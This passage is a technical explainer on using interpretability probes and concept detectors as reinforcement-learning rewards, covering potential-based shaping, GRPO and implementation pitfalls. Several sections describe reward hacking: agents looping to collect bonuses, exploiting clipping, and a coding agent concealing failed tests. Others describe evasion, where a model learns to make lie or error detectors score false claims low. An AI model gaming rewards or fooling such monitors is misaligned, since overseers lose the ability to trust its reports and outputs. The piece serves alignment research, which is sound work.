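# When interpretability-derived concept rewards change what an agent learns to optimize

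## Rewards, policies and concept detectors

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot controller or a language model, by scoring its behaviour and adjusting the agent so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. These scores are called rewards. Most rewards come from outside the agent, such as points in a game, a passed software test or a human rating, but researchers have also begun to compute rewards from the agent's internal activity. A concept detector is a function that takes a neural network's activations (the numbers its units produce while it processes an input) and returns a score for the presence of one concept, such as honesty, factual error or progress. A concept reward is any reward term computed from that score, and the task reward is whatever the agent would train on without it. The simplest concept reward is a plain bonus, which adds a fixed multiple of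 the detector's score to the task reward.

Whether this helps depends partly on the mathematics of rewards and partly on how well the detector tracks its concept.

### States, actions and returns

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a lecture on a 1999 paper by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell, uses an example small enough to work by hand. A bicycle stands at the first of four positions in a row, with a goal just beyond the fourth. The state is the bicycle's position, and the actions are to move left or right. The transition rule gives the next state for each state and action, or the probability of each possible next state if chance is involved. Every move earns −1, except the move into the goal, which earns 100 and ends the episode.

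The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 1, future rewards do not shrink, so riding straight to the goal gives a return of −1 − 1 − 1 + 100 = 97. With γ = 0.99, the return is about 94. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. An optimal policy has the highest expected return from every state, and here it is "always go right". A policy that shuttles forever between the first two positions has a return of −100 at γ = 0.99.

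The same framework applies to language models. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) describes a token-by-token version, in which the state is the prompt plus all the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the transition appends that token to the text. An episode is one finished response, and only its last token earns a reward. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a coarser version, common in practice, that treats the whole response as one action with one reward and sets γ = 1. The choice matters for concept rewards because a detector can score every token, while the usual task reward comes only at the end.

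### From reward to update

In policy-gradient training, the model samples responses, each response receives a reward, and an update to the network's weights makes the sampled tokens more or less probable. The direction and size of the change depend on the advantage A, which is the reward minus a baseline such as the average reward. Responses with rewards above the baseline become more probable, and those with rewards below it become less probable. The update follows the average of A · ∇log π(action | state) over the samples, where π is the policy. Subtracting the baseline reduces noise without changing the update's average direction. In the version given in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, no gradient passes through the advantage, so the reward enters the update only as a number. An agent trained this way on a concept reward therefore gets scores for its responses but no direct information about the detector's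 internal weights. Over many updates, it can still drift towards whatever raises those scores.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which takes its baseline from the model's other answers to the same prompt. The model wrote 64 responses to each question. The algorithm subtracted the group's mean reward from each response's reward, divided by the group's standard deviation, and assigned the result to every token of the response. Four responses with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 1 get advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that a group whose rewards are all equal contributes almost nothing to the update, however many of the answers were wrong. A concept reward changes this by making the rewards differ. Suppose all four responses solve the task and a plain bonus adds 0.01, 0.02,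 0.03 and 0.04 to their rewards. Dividing by the tiny standard deviation turns those differences into advantages from about −1.3 to +1.3, slightly larger than the ones that separated right from wrong answers in the first example. Lambert describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that drops the division because dividing favours groups with little spread.

A KL penalty discourages training from moving the model far from a reference model, usually the model as it stood before this stage of training. The KL divergence compares the two models' output distributions, and it grows large when the trained model puts much probability on text to which the reference model gives little. Training subtracts β times this quantity from the objective, so a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference. Lambert derives the optimal policy under this penalty, which takes the reference model's probability for each response,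 multiplies it by exp(reward/β), and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. This policy favors high-reward responses but still gives probability to others, rather than always producing the top-scoring one. *DeepSeekMath* used β = 0.04, but many recent training runs for reasoning models omit the penalty.

### How a probe becomes a detector

Most concept detectors are probes, small classifiers that researchers train on activations. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained theirs to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. They collected prompts, labelled each as an attack or as benign, ran the prompts through the language model and recorded the activations at one middle layer. A linear probe then computes

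p = sigmoid(w·h + b).

Here h is the vector of activations (for this kind of probe, the average over the text's tokens), w is a vector of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and the sigmoid function maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. When w·h + b is 0, the score is 0.5; at 2 it is 0.88, and at −2 it is 0.12. Training adjusts w and b to reduce the cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as p moves away from the correct label. It doesn't change the language model's weights. The vector w defines a direction in the space of activations, and the score rises as the activations move along it. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) uses a cruder way to find such a direction, taking the difference between the average activations of successful and failed attempts at a problem.

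Probes take little extra computation to run because the model computes the activations anyway, and this is much of their appeal as a source of reward. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Google's Gemma model to repair its own false claims, using probe scores as part of the reward. They put the cost of computing rewards for the first 300 training steps at about $3,818, and estimated that using a larger model with web search would have cost about $344,064. The larger model had still supplied the labels used to train the probes. A probe learns to reproduce its labels, including the mistakes about the concept made by the person or model that supplied them.

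Detectors can also come from sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn to rebuild activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active for any given input. Training one requires no concept labels. A researcher looks at the texts on which a feature is most active, names the feature ("deception", say), and can then use its strength as a score. The risk is then that the name misdescribes the feature, rather than that the labels are wrong. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) instead uses a fixed sparse autoencoder to study what training changes inside a model.

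### Measuring a detector's accuracy

A detector's score becomes a yes-or-no decision when someone sets a threshold and flags everything above it. The true positive rate is the share of real instances of the concept that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of non-instances that it flags. Suppose 100 of 1,000 responses contain a false claim. If a detector flags 80 of those 100 and 45 of the other 900, its true positive rate is 80% and its false positive rate is 5%. Even at these rates, more than a third of the flagged responses (45 of 125) contain no false claim.

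Lowering the threshold raises both the true positive rate and the false positive rate. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises this trade-off over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen instance of the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen non-instance, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect ranking. A good AUROC does not guarantee a good true positive rate in use. Prasad and colleagues' probe for classifying claims as false or supported reached an AUROC of 0.94 on validation data. On text from the trained model, the probe read that model's activations, and another probe had to find the claims first. With a threshold of 0.7, this setup caught 56% of false claims in one setting and 61% in another.

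GRPO compares only responses to the same prompt, so it also matters which pairs the AUROC compares. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* computes AUROC within each problem, which measures how often a successful attempt scores higher than a failed attempt at the same problem. A detector could have a high overall AUROC because it separates easy prompts from hard ones, yet rank the responses to any single prompt no better than chance. Used as a reward under GRPO, it would then supply only noise.

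A detector is calibrated if about 80% of the cases it scores at 0.8 are instances of the concept, and likewise for other scores. The expected calibration error, which *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) uses, is the average gap between stated and actual frequency. A detector can rank cases well and still be poorly calibrated. In *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), which compares monitors for a language model's sensitivity to shortcuts in physics problems, the monitor with the highest AUROC (0.772) also had the highest calibration error (0.171). A monitor that used hidden activations alone had a slightly lower AUROC (0.760) and a much lower error (0.104). Calibration matters for plain bonuses because the reward depends on the scores' values as well as their order. Squaring every score, for example, leaves the AUROC unchanged but changes the agent's reward.

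These figures hold only for the data used to measure them. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. The lie detector in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) responded mostly to whether a statement was true, but it also relied partly on spurious correlations, and the researchers could write a response by hand that exploited them. A detector's score is therefore an imperfect measure of the concept even before any agent trains against it.

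### A changed optimum and a broken detector

A concept reward can change what an agent learns to optimize in two ways, and the bicycle shows one of them. To encourage progress, Klassen adds 3 to the reward for each of the three moves to the right that stop short of the goal, and leaves the move into the goal at 100. Each of those three moves now earns +2 and a move left still earns −1, so a step back and a step forward again together earn +1. With γ = 1, the straight ride returns 106 and each such detour adds 1, so the bicycle does best by never reaching the goal. Discounting can prevent this. The straight ride is still optimal at γ = 0.99, but moving back and forth becomes optimal once γ passes roughly 0.995. A similar failure occurred in 1998, when Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for driving towards a goal without punishing it for driving away, and it rode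 in circles around its starting point.

Now suppose the extra 3 comes from a progress detector that fires on every move to the right, including the move into the goal, and on nothing else. The detector makes no mistakes, but the best policy still changes, so improving the detector won't help. Potential-based shaping fixes the problem by changing the form of the reward so that it also subtracts 3 each time the bicycle moves back.

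The other change is in the link between score and concept. Suppose the designer subtracts a factual-error score from a language model's reward. The model can respond by making fewer false claims, or by phrasing false claims in ways that the detector scores low. The latter is evasion, in which the detector's score for an unwanted concept falls while the concept itself remains. Evasion can happen because the model's responses become unlike those in the detector's training data. If the detector is live, meaning that it reads the network being trained, the network's activations can also change so that the same false sentence scores lower than before. A frozen detector reads a fixed copy of the network, so changes in the trained network's activations can't lower the score of the same sentence, but changes in the responses still can lead to evasion.

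The two changes can overlap, because a frozen detector with blind spots still defines a fixed reward, and the optimal policy for that reward may well exploit a blind spot. A workable test is whether a perfectly accurate detector would fix the problem. If it would, the detector is at fault; if not, as with the bicycle, the fault is in how the designer turned the score into a reward. The training curve cannot distinguish the two cases, because total reward rises in both.

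### Hints and goals

Whether a change in what the agent optimizes counts as a failure depends on what the concept reward is for. The reward can be a hint, which speeds up learning of a task that the task reward already defines correctly, or a goal, which adds something the designer wants but the task reward leaves out. Klassen describes reward shaping as a hint, where the agent learns on the modified reward and its policy is then used on the original problem. Prasad and colleagues used their probes for a goal. They wanted fewer false claims, and their reward multiplied the probe's score by two quality ratings, with no separate check of the facts.

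Whether a concept reward should change the optimal policy depends on whether it is meant as a hint or a goal. A hint should have policy invariance, meaning that adding it leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, so any change is a defect. A reward meant as a goal must be able to change the best policy, because otherwise it could not make honesty earn more reward where dishonesty did before. Detector errors become part of what the agent optimizes when the reward is a goal, but they mostly waste training time when it is a hint whose form preserves the optimum.

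The same detector can serve either purpose. For example, a team might add an honesty bonus to a coding agent because it expects candid notes about failing tests to help the agent debug. The bonus is then a hint, and the team can judge its success by the share of programs that work. If the team instead wants the agent to admit a failure even when concealing it would score better, the bonus is a goal, and some loss of task reward may be acceptable. The team has to decide which it wants before training starts, because afterwards it is too easy to call any drop in task reward intended.

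## Adding a concept reward that leaves the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that added rewards of a certain form never change which policies are optimal, and that rewards of any other form do change them in at least some environment. The first result is similar to one that Porteus published in 1975 as the "transformation method", according to *Reward Shaping* (2023), a set of course notes.

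### The theorem and its proof

Let R(s, a, s′) be the task reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′. The designer adds a second reward F(s, a, s′), and the agent trains on R + F. To build F, the designer picks a potential function Φ, which gives each state a number, and sets

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the task's own discount factor. This is potential-based shaping. The theorem is that a policy is then optimal for R + F exactly when it is optimal for R. The choice of Φ is free. It can be a careful estimate or pure noise, and the optimal policies stay the same.

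To prove this, follow the agent through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and add up what F contributes to the return:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁), and the second, once multiplied out, contains −γΦ(s₁). These cancel. So do the two terms in Φ(s₂), and every later pair. After n steps only the two ends of the sum remain:

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

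In an endless episode the first of these terms shrinks to nothing, provided that γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. In an episode that ends, the designer removes it by giving every terminal state a potential of 0. Either way,

shaped return = task return − Φ(s₀).

The agent's policy does not affect its starting state, so the added reward shifts every policy's return by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. This is also true when outcomes are random, because the equation holds for every sequence of states and therefore for averages over them.

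*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) develops the physics analogy suggested by the word "potential". The energy needed to lift a weight depends on its starting and ending heights, not on the route between them. Likewise, the shaping reward for a whole episode depends only on the first and last states.

The proof shows that shaping preserves the ranking of all policies, which is stronger than the theorem's claim that the best policy stays the best. A policy whose return is 0.2 short of the optimum is still 0.2 short after shaping. Klassen states the same result for single decisions. If the agent follows any fixed policy after its first action, shaping lowers the value of every action in state s by Φ(s), so the differences in value between those actions do not change. Training rarely ends at an exact optimum, so the stronger property is the one that matters in practice.

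### The detector's score as a potential

Write D(s) for the detector's score in state s, and set Φ(s) = c · D(s) for some multiple c. On each step the agent now earns

c · [γD(s′) − D(s)].

A plain bonus rewards the agent at every step according to its concept score, so the agent keeps collecting reward for as long as the score stays high. Shaping instead rewards the agent when the score rises and penalizes it when the score falls. This adds trivial work, because the trainer only has to subtract the previous score from the current one.

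An example with two states shows the difference. In state A, a coding agent has a finished draft. It can submit the draft for a reward of 5, or receive 0 and move to state B, where it reviews its work. In B it can submit for 4 or keep reviewing for 0. Submitting ends the episode, and γ = 0.9. A detector for "careful checking" fires only in B. The table compares three policies under the task reward alone, under a plain bonus of 1 for each step that enters B or stays there, and under shaping with Φ(B) = 1 and Φ = 0 elsewhere.

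| Policy, starting from A | Task reward | Plain bonus of 1 | Shaping with Φ(B) = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submit at once | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Enter B, then submit | 0 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 | 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6 | 0.9 + 0.9 × (4 − 1) = 3.6 |
| Stay in B forever | 0 | 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 | 0.9 − 0.1 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0 |

The last column uses three shaping rewards. Entering B earns 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. Each further step in B earns 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1. Submitting from B earns 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1, on top of the task reward of 4. For the agent that never leaves, the discounted penalties of 0.1 total 0.1 × 9 = 0.9, which cancels the reward for entering.

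Under the plain bonus of b per arrival, endless reviewing is worth b/(1 − 0.9) = 10b, so the agent does best by never submitting if b is above 0.5. An agent already in B would get only 4 for submitting, so it keeps reviewing once b passes 0.4. With b = 0.45, an agent that starts in A still submits at once, so a test that always starts in A would miss the problem.

Shaping has no such threshold. With Φ(B) = 100, entering B adds 90 and submitting from there subtracts 100, so the return for passing through B is still 90 + 0.9 × (4 − 100) = 3.6. If the detector also scores A, say Φ(A) = 0.3, all three returns drop by 0.3, to 4.7, 3.3 and −0.3, so their order stays the same.

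The multiple c can be negative if the detector tracks something unwanted. With Φ(B) = −1, entering B gives a reward of −0.9 and each further step there gives 0.1. These later rewards don't encourage the agent to stay, because they add up to 0.9 after discounting and only cancel the entry penalty. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) corrects a common misstatement about loops. Single steps around a loop can earn positive shaping rewards, but the agent cannot raise its total return by looping.

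In the token-by-token version for language models, the shaping reward for each token comes from the change in score that the token brings. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) shows that the proof still holds when the potential depends on the full history, as long as the potential is bounded and ends at zero. With γ = 1, the rewards for these changes add up to c times the difference between the final score and the prompt's score. The last step must then subtract c times the final score, because the finished text is a terminal state with potential 0. Every response to a given prompt therefore receives the same total shaping reward, −Φ(prompt).

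The common setup treats a whole response as one action, so potential-based shaping adds the same constant to the reward of every response in a group. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which removes the constant, and the concept reward has no effect on the update. Shaping can work as a hint only where the algorithm assigns credit to separate tokens or steps.

### What the converse rules out

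*Robusta* (2021), a paper on automated feature selection, takes its wording of the second half of the 1999 theorem from the original. Roughly, if no Φ exists for which F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), then there are some transition rules and some task reward R for which no policy that is optimal for R + F is optimal for R. These transition rules and R can depend on F, so the theorem implies only that each such F does harm in some environment, not that it does harm in every environment or in the one the designer has in mind.

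Comparing two routes shows why. Under potential-based shaping, routes with the same start, end and length collect the same total added reward, because that total depends only on the ends and the number of steps. Suppose instead that F adds 1 more to the first route than to the second. In an environment where the agent's only choice is between these routes, the task reward could be 0.5 higher for the second. The second route is then optimal under the task reward alone, but the first is optimal under R + F, by a margin of 0.5. *Shaping* (Parr, 2024), a set of lecture slides, gives the version for loops, which is that the added rewards around any closed loop must sum to zero when γ = 1.

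A plain bonus almost never has potential form. If any state can follow any other, it would have to satisfy c · D(s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for every pair of states. The left side does not depend on s, so Φ must be constant, and then D must be constant too. A plain bonus therefore leaves the best policy unchanged in all environments only when the detector gives every state the same score and so cannot detect the concept.

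In a particular environment a plain bonus can still be harmless. A bonus of 0.3 in the reviewing example leaves the best action unchanged in both states. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues describe exactly how much freedom there is when the transitions are fixed. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), they prove that a new reward keeps the same optimal policies if and only if some function Ψ of the state satisfies

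expected [new reward + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every action in every state, with equality for the originally optimal actions and no others. Ψ plays the part of the new optimal values. The condition allows far more than potential-based shaping does, but checking it requires knowing which actions are optimal, and a team that knew this would have no need of a hint.

Knowing part of how the environment works may not give a designer more safe rewards to choose from. The original proof of the converse assumes that the designer knows nothing about the transitions, so any state might follow any other. Jenner and colleagues weakened this assumption. For instance, a designer may know that the agent moves on a grid and cannot jump across it, but not know where the walls are. Bounded potential-based shaping is still the only added reward that leaves the best policy unchanged for every arrangement of walls,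 provided the agent could have a choice between neighbouring squares.

The converse matters more when a team will use the reward widely. A modest plain bonus may be fine for one small environment that has been checked by hand. But teams that train language models usually apply one reward formula to thousands of different tasks, so the relevant guarantee is one that covers all environments. For example, the bonus of 0.3 fails if the rewards for submitting are halved, because submitting at once is then worth 2.5 and reviewing forever is worth 3.

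### A first guess that experience overrides

If shaping leaves the optimum alone, it is fair to ask what it does change. In 2003 Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, gave an exact answer for one family of algorithms. In Q-learning the agent keeps a table of Q-values, which are estimates of the future reward from taking each action in each state. After each step it corrects the entry it has just used:

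Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)].

Here r is the reward received, α is a learning rate between 0 and 1, and the maximum runs over the actions available in s′.

Wiewiora compares two learners. One receives shaping rewards and starts with a table of zeros. The other receives only the task reward, but every entry in its table starts at Φ(s) instead of 0. Suppose both go through the same experiences, and suppose that up to some moment each entry of the second table equals the matching entry of the first plus Φ(s). The second learner's next correction is

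r + γ max[Q(s′, ·) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)].

Since Φ(s′) is the same for every action, it can move outside the maximum, which gives

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a).

This is the same correction that the first learner makes with its shaping reward, so the two tables change by equal amounts at every step and still differ by Φ(s) throughout training. If the learners choose actions by comparing Q-values within a state, as nearly all methods do, they also behave identically, because adding Φ(s) to every action's Q-value in a state doesn't change the comparison.

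So the detector supplies a first guess about how good each state is, and experience then overrides it. Suppose in the reviewing example that the guess is badly wrong, with Φ(B) = 10, and that the learner starts with this guess in its table. Set α = 1, so that each new estimate replaces the old one. At first, the estimate for entering B is 0.9 × 10 = 9, above the 5 for submitting at once, so the agent goes to B. Suppose it has already tried submitting from there, so its estimate for doing so is 4. Each step of further reviewing multiplies the estimate for reviewing by 0.9, from 10 to 9, then to 8.1, until the ninth step brings it to 3.87. Submitting now has the higher estimate. The next time the agent enters B from A, the estimate for entering falls to 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. Once it has also tried submitting from A, it has no reason to go back to B. The bad guess has wasted about a dozen steps.

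The delay can be much longer in larger problems. Wiewiora points out that when the starting values are below the true ones, the time an agent needs to first reach a goal may grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. When the starting values are too high and the environment is deterministic, the time grows only polynomially. This suggests that a detector score that is too low can do more harm than one that is too high, because a high score wastes some visits while a low one can keep the agent away from a region it needs to find. Policy invariance ensures only that an agent that explores enough will end up with the right policy, so it doesn't prevent either problem.

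The equivalence is exact for tables of Q-values and close relatives of Q-learning. Bahrpeyma cautions against extending it to neural networks that approximate the values, or to agents whose choices depend on the absolute size of the values. A language model trained with GRPO has no table of Q-values, so the first guess is only an analogy there.

By the same reasoning, the ideal Φ(s) is the return that an optimal policy would get from s, since the best first guess is the right answer. In the reviewing example, that means Φ(A) = 5 and Φ(B) = 4. The shaped reward for submitting from A is then 5 − 5 = 0, and for entering B it is 0.9 × 4 − 5 = −1.4. Submitting from B earns 4 − 4 = 0, and staying there earns 0.9 × 4 − 4 = −0.4. The best action in each state earns 0 immediately and every worse action earns less, so an agent can find the optimal policy without looking ahead.

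Nobody knows the ideal potential before training, but a rough estimate may be enough. In one experiment that Klassen describes, an agent crosses a grid and receives a reward of −1 per step. Each attempted move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise goes in a random direction. Ng and colleagues set Φ to minus the number of squares left to the goal, divided by 0.8, which is roughly the total reward still to come. Detectors for progress or likely success are suited to providing this kind of estimate because these concepts concern future task reward. If a probe gives the probability p that an attempt will succeed, and success earns 10, the natural potential is 10p. An honesty detector isn't linked to task reward in this way unless honesty helps with the task.

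Recent work on language models and robots uses potentials in this way, but not all of it keeps the theorem's guarantee. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on the guarantee that the order of policies stays the same even if the potential, which it learns with a vision-language model's help, is wrong. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) trains a language model to write computer-checked proofs and takes an increasing function of the value of a partial proof as its ideal potential. The resulting signal is positive while the proof is free of errors, negative at the first error and zero afterwards. The true values are unknown, and the paper treats this construction as a model of what a good step-by-step signal should look like, without claiming a formal guarantee. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for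 Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), which concerns tasks such as web navigation, gives up strict invariance in exchange for progress signals that are easier to learn from. That trade is defensible when the team can measure task success directly and would notice a changed optimum, but harder to defend without such a measure.

### Why invariance cannot install a preference

The theorem also limits the use of potential-based concept rewards for safety, because they can't make honesty optimal when the task reward favors dishonesty. Suppose a coding agent's tests have failed. If it conceals the failure, the user accepts the work and the task reward is 1. If it admits the failure, the task reward is 0.6. The designer adds an honesty detector's score as a potential. Both returns fall by Φ(s₀), so concealment still returns 0.4 more.

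Neither a larger multiple nor a perfect detector changes which policy is best. With c = 1,000, the agent earns a huge reward as it starts to write the admission, then loses all of it when the episode ends. The concept reward's net effect is to subtract Φ(s₀) from every return, which protects the task from a faulty detector but also prevents an accurate one from making honesty the best policy.

A different formula with the same guarantee would not help either. Skalse and colleagues asked which changes to a reward preserve every preference between gambles, such as a coin flip between two courses of events. They found only three, which can be used alone or combined: multiplying the reward by a positive constant, applying potential-based shaping with the same potential in every starting state, and changing the reward for transitions that the agent can never reach. Any concept reward that gives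 honesty more weight relative to other outcomes must therefore fall outside this set. Some rewards outside the set reorder the inferior policies but keep the same optimal ones, so they cannot make a previously suboptimal policy optimal.

Shaping also can't break ties between optimal policies. If concealing and admitting both earn 1, both are optimal before shaping and remain optimal after it. The detector might influence which one the agent learns first, but the shaped reward would not keep the agent from switching to the other.

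A team might still see more honesty after training with an invariant reward, because the theorem describes optimal policies and real training runs stop short of them. The agent's Q-value for admitting the failure starts high, and the agent may not yet have had enough experience to correct it. This effect is not a reliable basis for safety, because further training on the same reward tends to gradually remove it, so the agent would become less honest as it became more competent at its task.

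A designer who wants to change the best policy must therefore give up invariance on purpose and choose carefully how to do it. Suppose the designer in the reviewing example wants one round of review before every submission, although the task reward makes this 1.4 worse than submitting at once. A plain bonus for each arrival in B cannot achieve this at any size. The bonus would have to exceed 1.4 for passing through B to beat submitting at once, but staying in B forever would then be worth more than 14, so the agent would never submit. A bonus of 1.5 that the agent can earn only once per episode does work. Submitting at once then returns 5, reviewing once before submitting returns 5.1, and staying in B forever returns 1.5.

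Prasad and colleagues used a reward that multiplied a probe's score by ratings for legibility and relevance, which does not have potential form. If they had kept only the two ratings as the task reward and added the probe's score as a potential, the best policy would have been to write whatever was rated most legible and relevant, whether or not it was true.

A detector can still help an agent learn honesty if another part of the reward makes honesty optimal. Suppose auditors check one in ten of the coding agent's reports and subtract 5 whenever they find a concealed failure. Concealing a failure then earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 on average, less than the 0.6 for admitting it, so honesty is the best policy. The agent may be slow to learn this, because nine in ten concealments go unpunished. An honesty detector used as a potential can steer the agent towards candid reports early in training. The detector's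 mistakes can delay learning, but they cannot change which policy is optimal.

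## Checking that the guarantee holds in a real training run

Policy invariance holds only if the shaping reward an agent receives on arriving in a state is subtracted when it leaves. In real training code, this cancellation can fail when an episode stops early, when the detector changes between arrival and departure, or when the score depends on the agent's action. None of these faults produces an error message, and some turn the shaping reward back into a plain bonus.

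### The end of the episode

When an episode stops after N steps, the potential of its last state adds a term γᴺΦ(s_N) to the total return unless the designer sets that potential to zero. The agent can influence where it finishes, so this term may favour one policy over another. Suppose γ = 1, a detector score serves as the potential, and a coding agent can finish in two ways. A working program with curt notes has a task return of 1 and a detector score of 0.2. A half-working program with careful-sounding notes has a task return of 0.7 and a score of 0.9. If the final potential is not set to zero, the totals are 1.2 and 1.6, leaving out the starting term, which is the same for both, so the worse program gets the higher total. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, credit the fix to Marek Grześ (2017), who sets the potential to zero at the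 last step of every episode, whatever state the agent is in.

The original theorem covered only tasks that never end and tasks that end in an absorbing state, which the agent enters and never leaves. In the theorem, the agent keeps receiving γΦ − Φ at every step in that state, and the discounted sum of these rewards cancels what it received on arrival. Training code stops adding up rewards when the episode ends, so the designer has to subtract the whole amount at that point.

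The potential usually has to be zeroed at time limits too. If the code zeroes it only when the agent declares itself finished, the agent can gain by running into its token limit with a high score. The exception is algorithms that treat a time limit as an interruption and add an estimate of the reward still to come from a critic, a second network that predicts future reward. Under shaping, the value of the cut-off state is its task value minus Φ(s_N), so an accurate estimate already subtracts the final potential. The trainer should then keep that potential in the shaping reward, because zeroing it would subtract it a second time.

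### Finished responses from a language model

For language models, whether shaping has any effect depends on how the last step is handled. With γ = 1 and a potential of c · D(text so far), the changes in potential over a response add up to c · [D(finished response) − D(prompt)].

Suppose the trainer keeps the final potential, c = 1, the prompt scores 0.2, and four finished responses score 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. Their shaping rewards are 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0. GRPO subtracts the group's mean of 0.3, which leaves 0.4, 0, −0.1 and −0.3. A plain bonus equal to the final score has a mean of 0.5 and leaves the same four numbers. A team can therefore implement the potential-based formula correctly for every token and still train on a plain bonus.

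If the trainer sets the final potential to zero, each of the four responses receives −0.2, which the group comparison removes. So when the trainer gives one reward per response, the concept reward either acts as a plain bonus or has no effect, whatever the choice of c or detector.

Some trainers instead credit each token with all the rewards from that token onwards. With the final potential at zero, the shaping part of that sum is −c · D(text before the token). This value doesn't depend on which token the model picks, so it acts as a baseline, which changes the noise in the updates but not their average direction. If the trainer credits each token only with its own shaping reward, or also with those of the next few tokens, it leaves out the later shaping rewards that cancel a rise in the score. Tokens that raise the score then become more probable whether or not they help with the task.

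Clipping can also break the cancellation. Suppose γ = 1 and the trainer limits every reward to the range from −1 to 1. An agent that raises its potential by 0.6 twice and then drops it by 1.2 receives 1.2 but loses only 1, so it gains 0.2 each time it repeats the cycle. Bahrpeyma lists reward normalisation, learned critics and replay buffers (stored past experience that the trainer reuses) among the parts of modern training systems that can determine whether the guarantee holds.

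### A detector that changes during training

Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko showed in 2012 that the potential may change while the agent learns. Their shaping reward is

γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t),

where t and t′ are the times at which the agent arrives in s and s′. The sum still cancels, because the amount that the agent pays on leaving s is the potential that s had when the agent arrived, even if the detector has since changed.

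In practice, the training code should store each score when the agent arrives and subtract that stored number later. Suppose γ = 1, a draft scores 0.5 when the agent reaches it, and a detector update raises the score to 0.8 before the agent moves on. Code that recomputes the score subtracts 0.8 after adding only 0.5, a net loss of 0.3 that the agent might avoid by taking another route. A replay buffer can cause the same mismatch if it holds some shaping rewards from an old detector and some from a new one. To prevent this, the trainer can recompute all of them with the same detector version before each use.

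A live detector's potential changes as the agent's weights change. Trainers commonly collect a batch of complete episodes with fixed weights before updating the network, so each episode has a single version of the potential and the sum cancels exactly. Long agent tasks can continue while the network is updating, so the trainer must store the detector's scores for those tasks.

The starting term also causes a problem. The shaped return is the task return minus Φ(s₀), and with a live detector, Φ(s₀) depends partly on the network's weights. The network could therefore raise its shaped return without changing its behaviour, by representing the prompt in a way that scores lower. An ordinary policy-gradient update doesn't encourage this, because it doesn't differentiate through the reward. A trainer that computes gradients through the detector does, and so does a search that keeps the version of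 the network with the highest total reward. Blocking those gradients fixes the first case, and comparing versions on task reward alone fixes the second. A frozen detector avoids both. Even then, Bahrpeyma says it is unresolved how the speed at which a shaping reward adapts relates to the stability of the agent's learning.

### Scores that depend on the action

Eric Wiewiora, Garrison Cottrell and Charles Elkan extended shaping in 2003 to potentials that score an action as well as a state:

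F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a).

This lets a designer recommend actions directly, but the term left after cancellation is now −Φ(s, a), which differs between actions. The learned Q-values equal the task's Q-values minus Φ(s, a). Suppose running the tests is worth 5 to a coding agent and submitting is worth 4, and the designer recommends the tests with a potential of 2. The shaped values are 3 and 4, so an agent that picks the highest value submits instead of running the recommended tests. Adding Φ(s, a) back whenever the agent chooses an action fixes this by restoring the values to 5 and 4.

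A language model trained with GRPO has no Q-values to correct, so this repair isn't available in the same form. The token-by-token version offers an alternative, because the text including each new token is the next state. A score for that text is therefore an ordinary state potential, provided the trainer credits the change in score to the token that caused it.

An indexing error can break the guarantee. The activations at a token's position already reflect that token. If the code assigns their score to the state before the token, the shaping rewards from that token onwards add up to −c · D(text including the token). Training then pushes the model away from tokens that the detector scores highly, which is the opposite of the intended hint.

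### Turning a bonus into a potential

Designers usually start with a bonus, such as "add 1 for each move towards the goal", and it may be hard to express it as a potential. In 2015 Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, proposed to let the agent learn the potential. While it learns its ordinary Q-values, it also learns a second value function Φ, for which the reward is the bonus b with its sign reversed. Once this has converged, then on average

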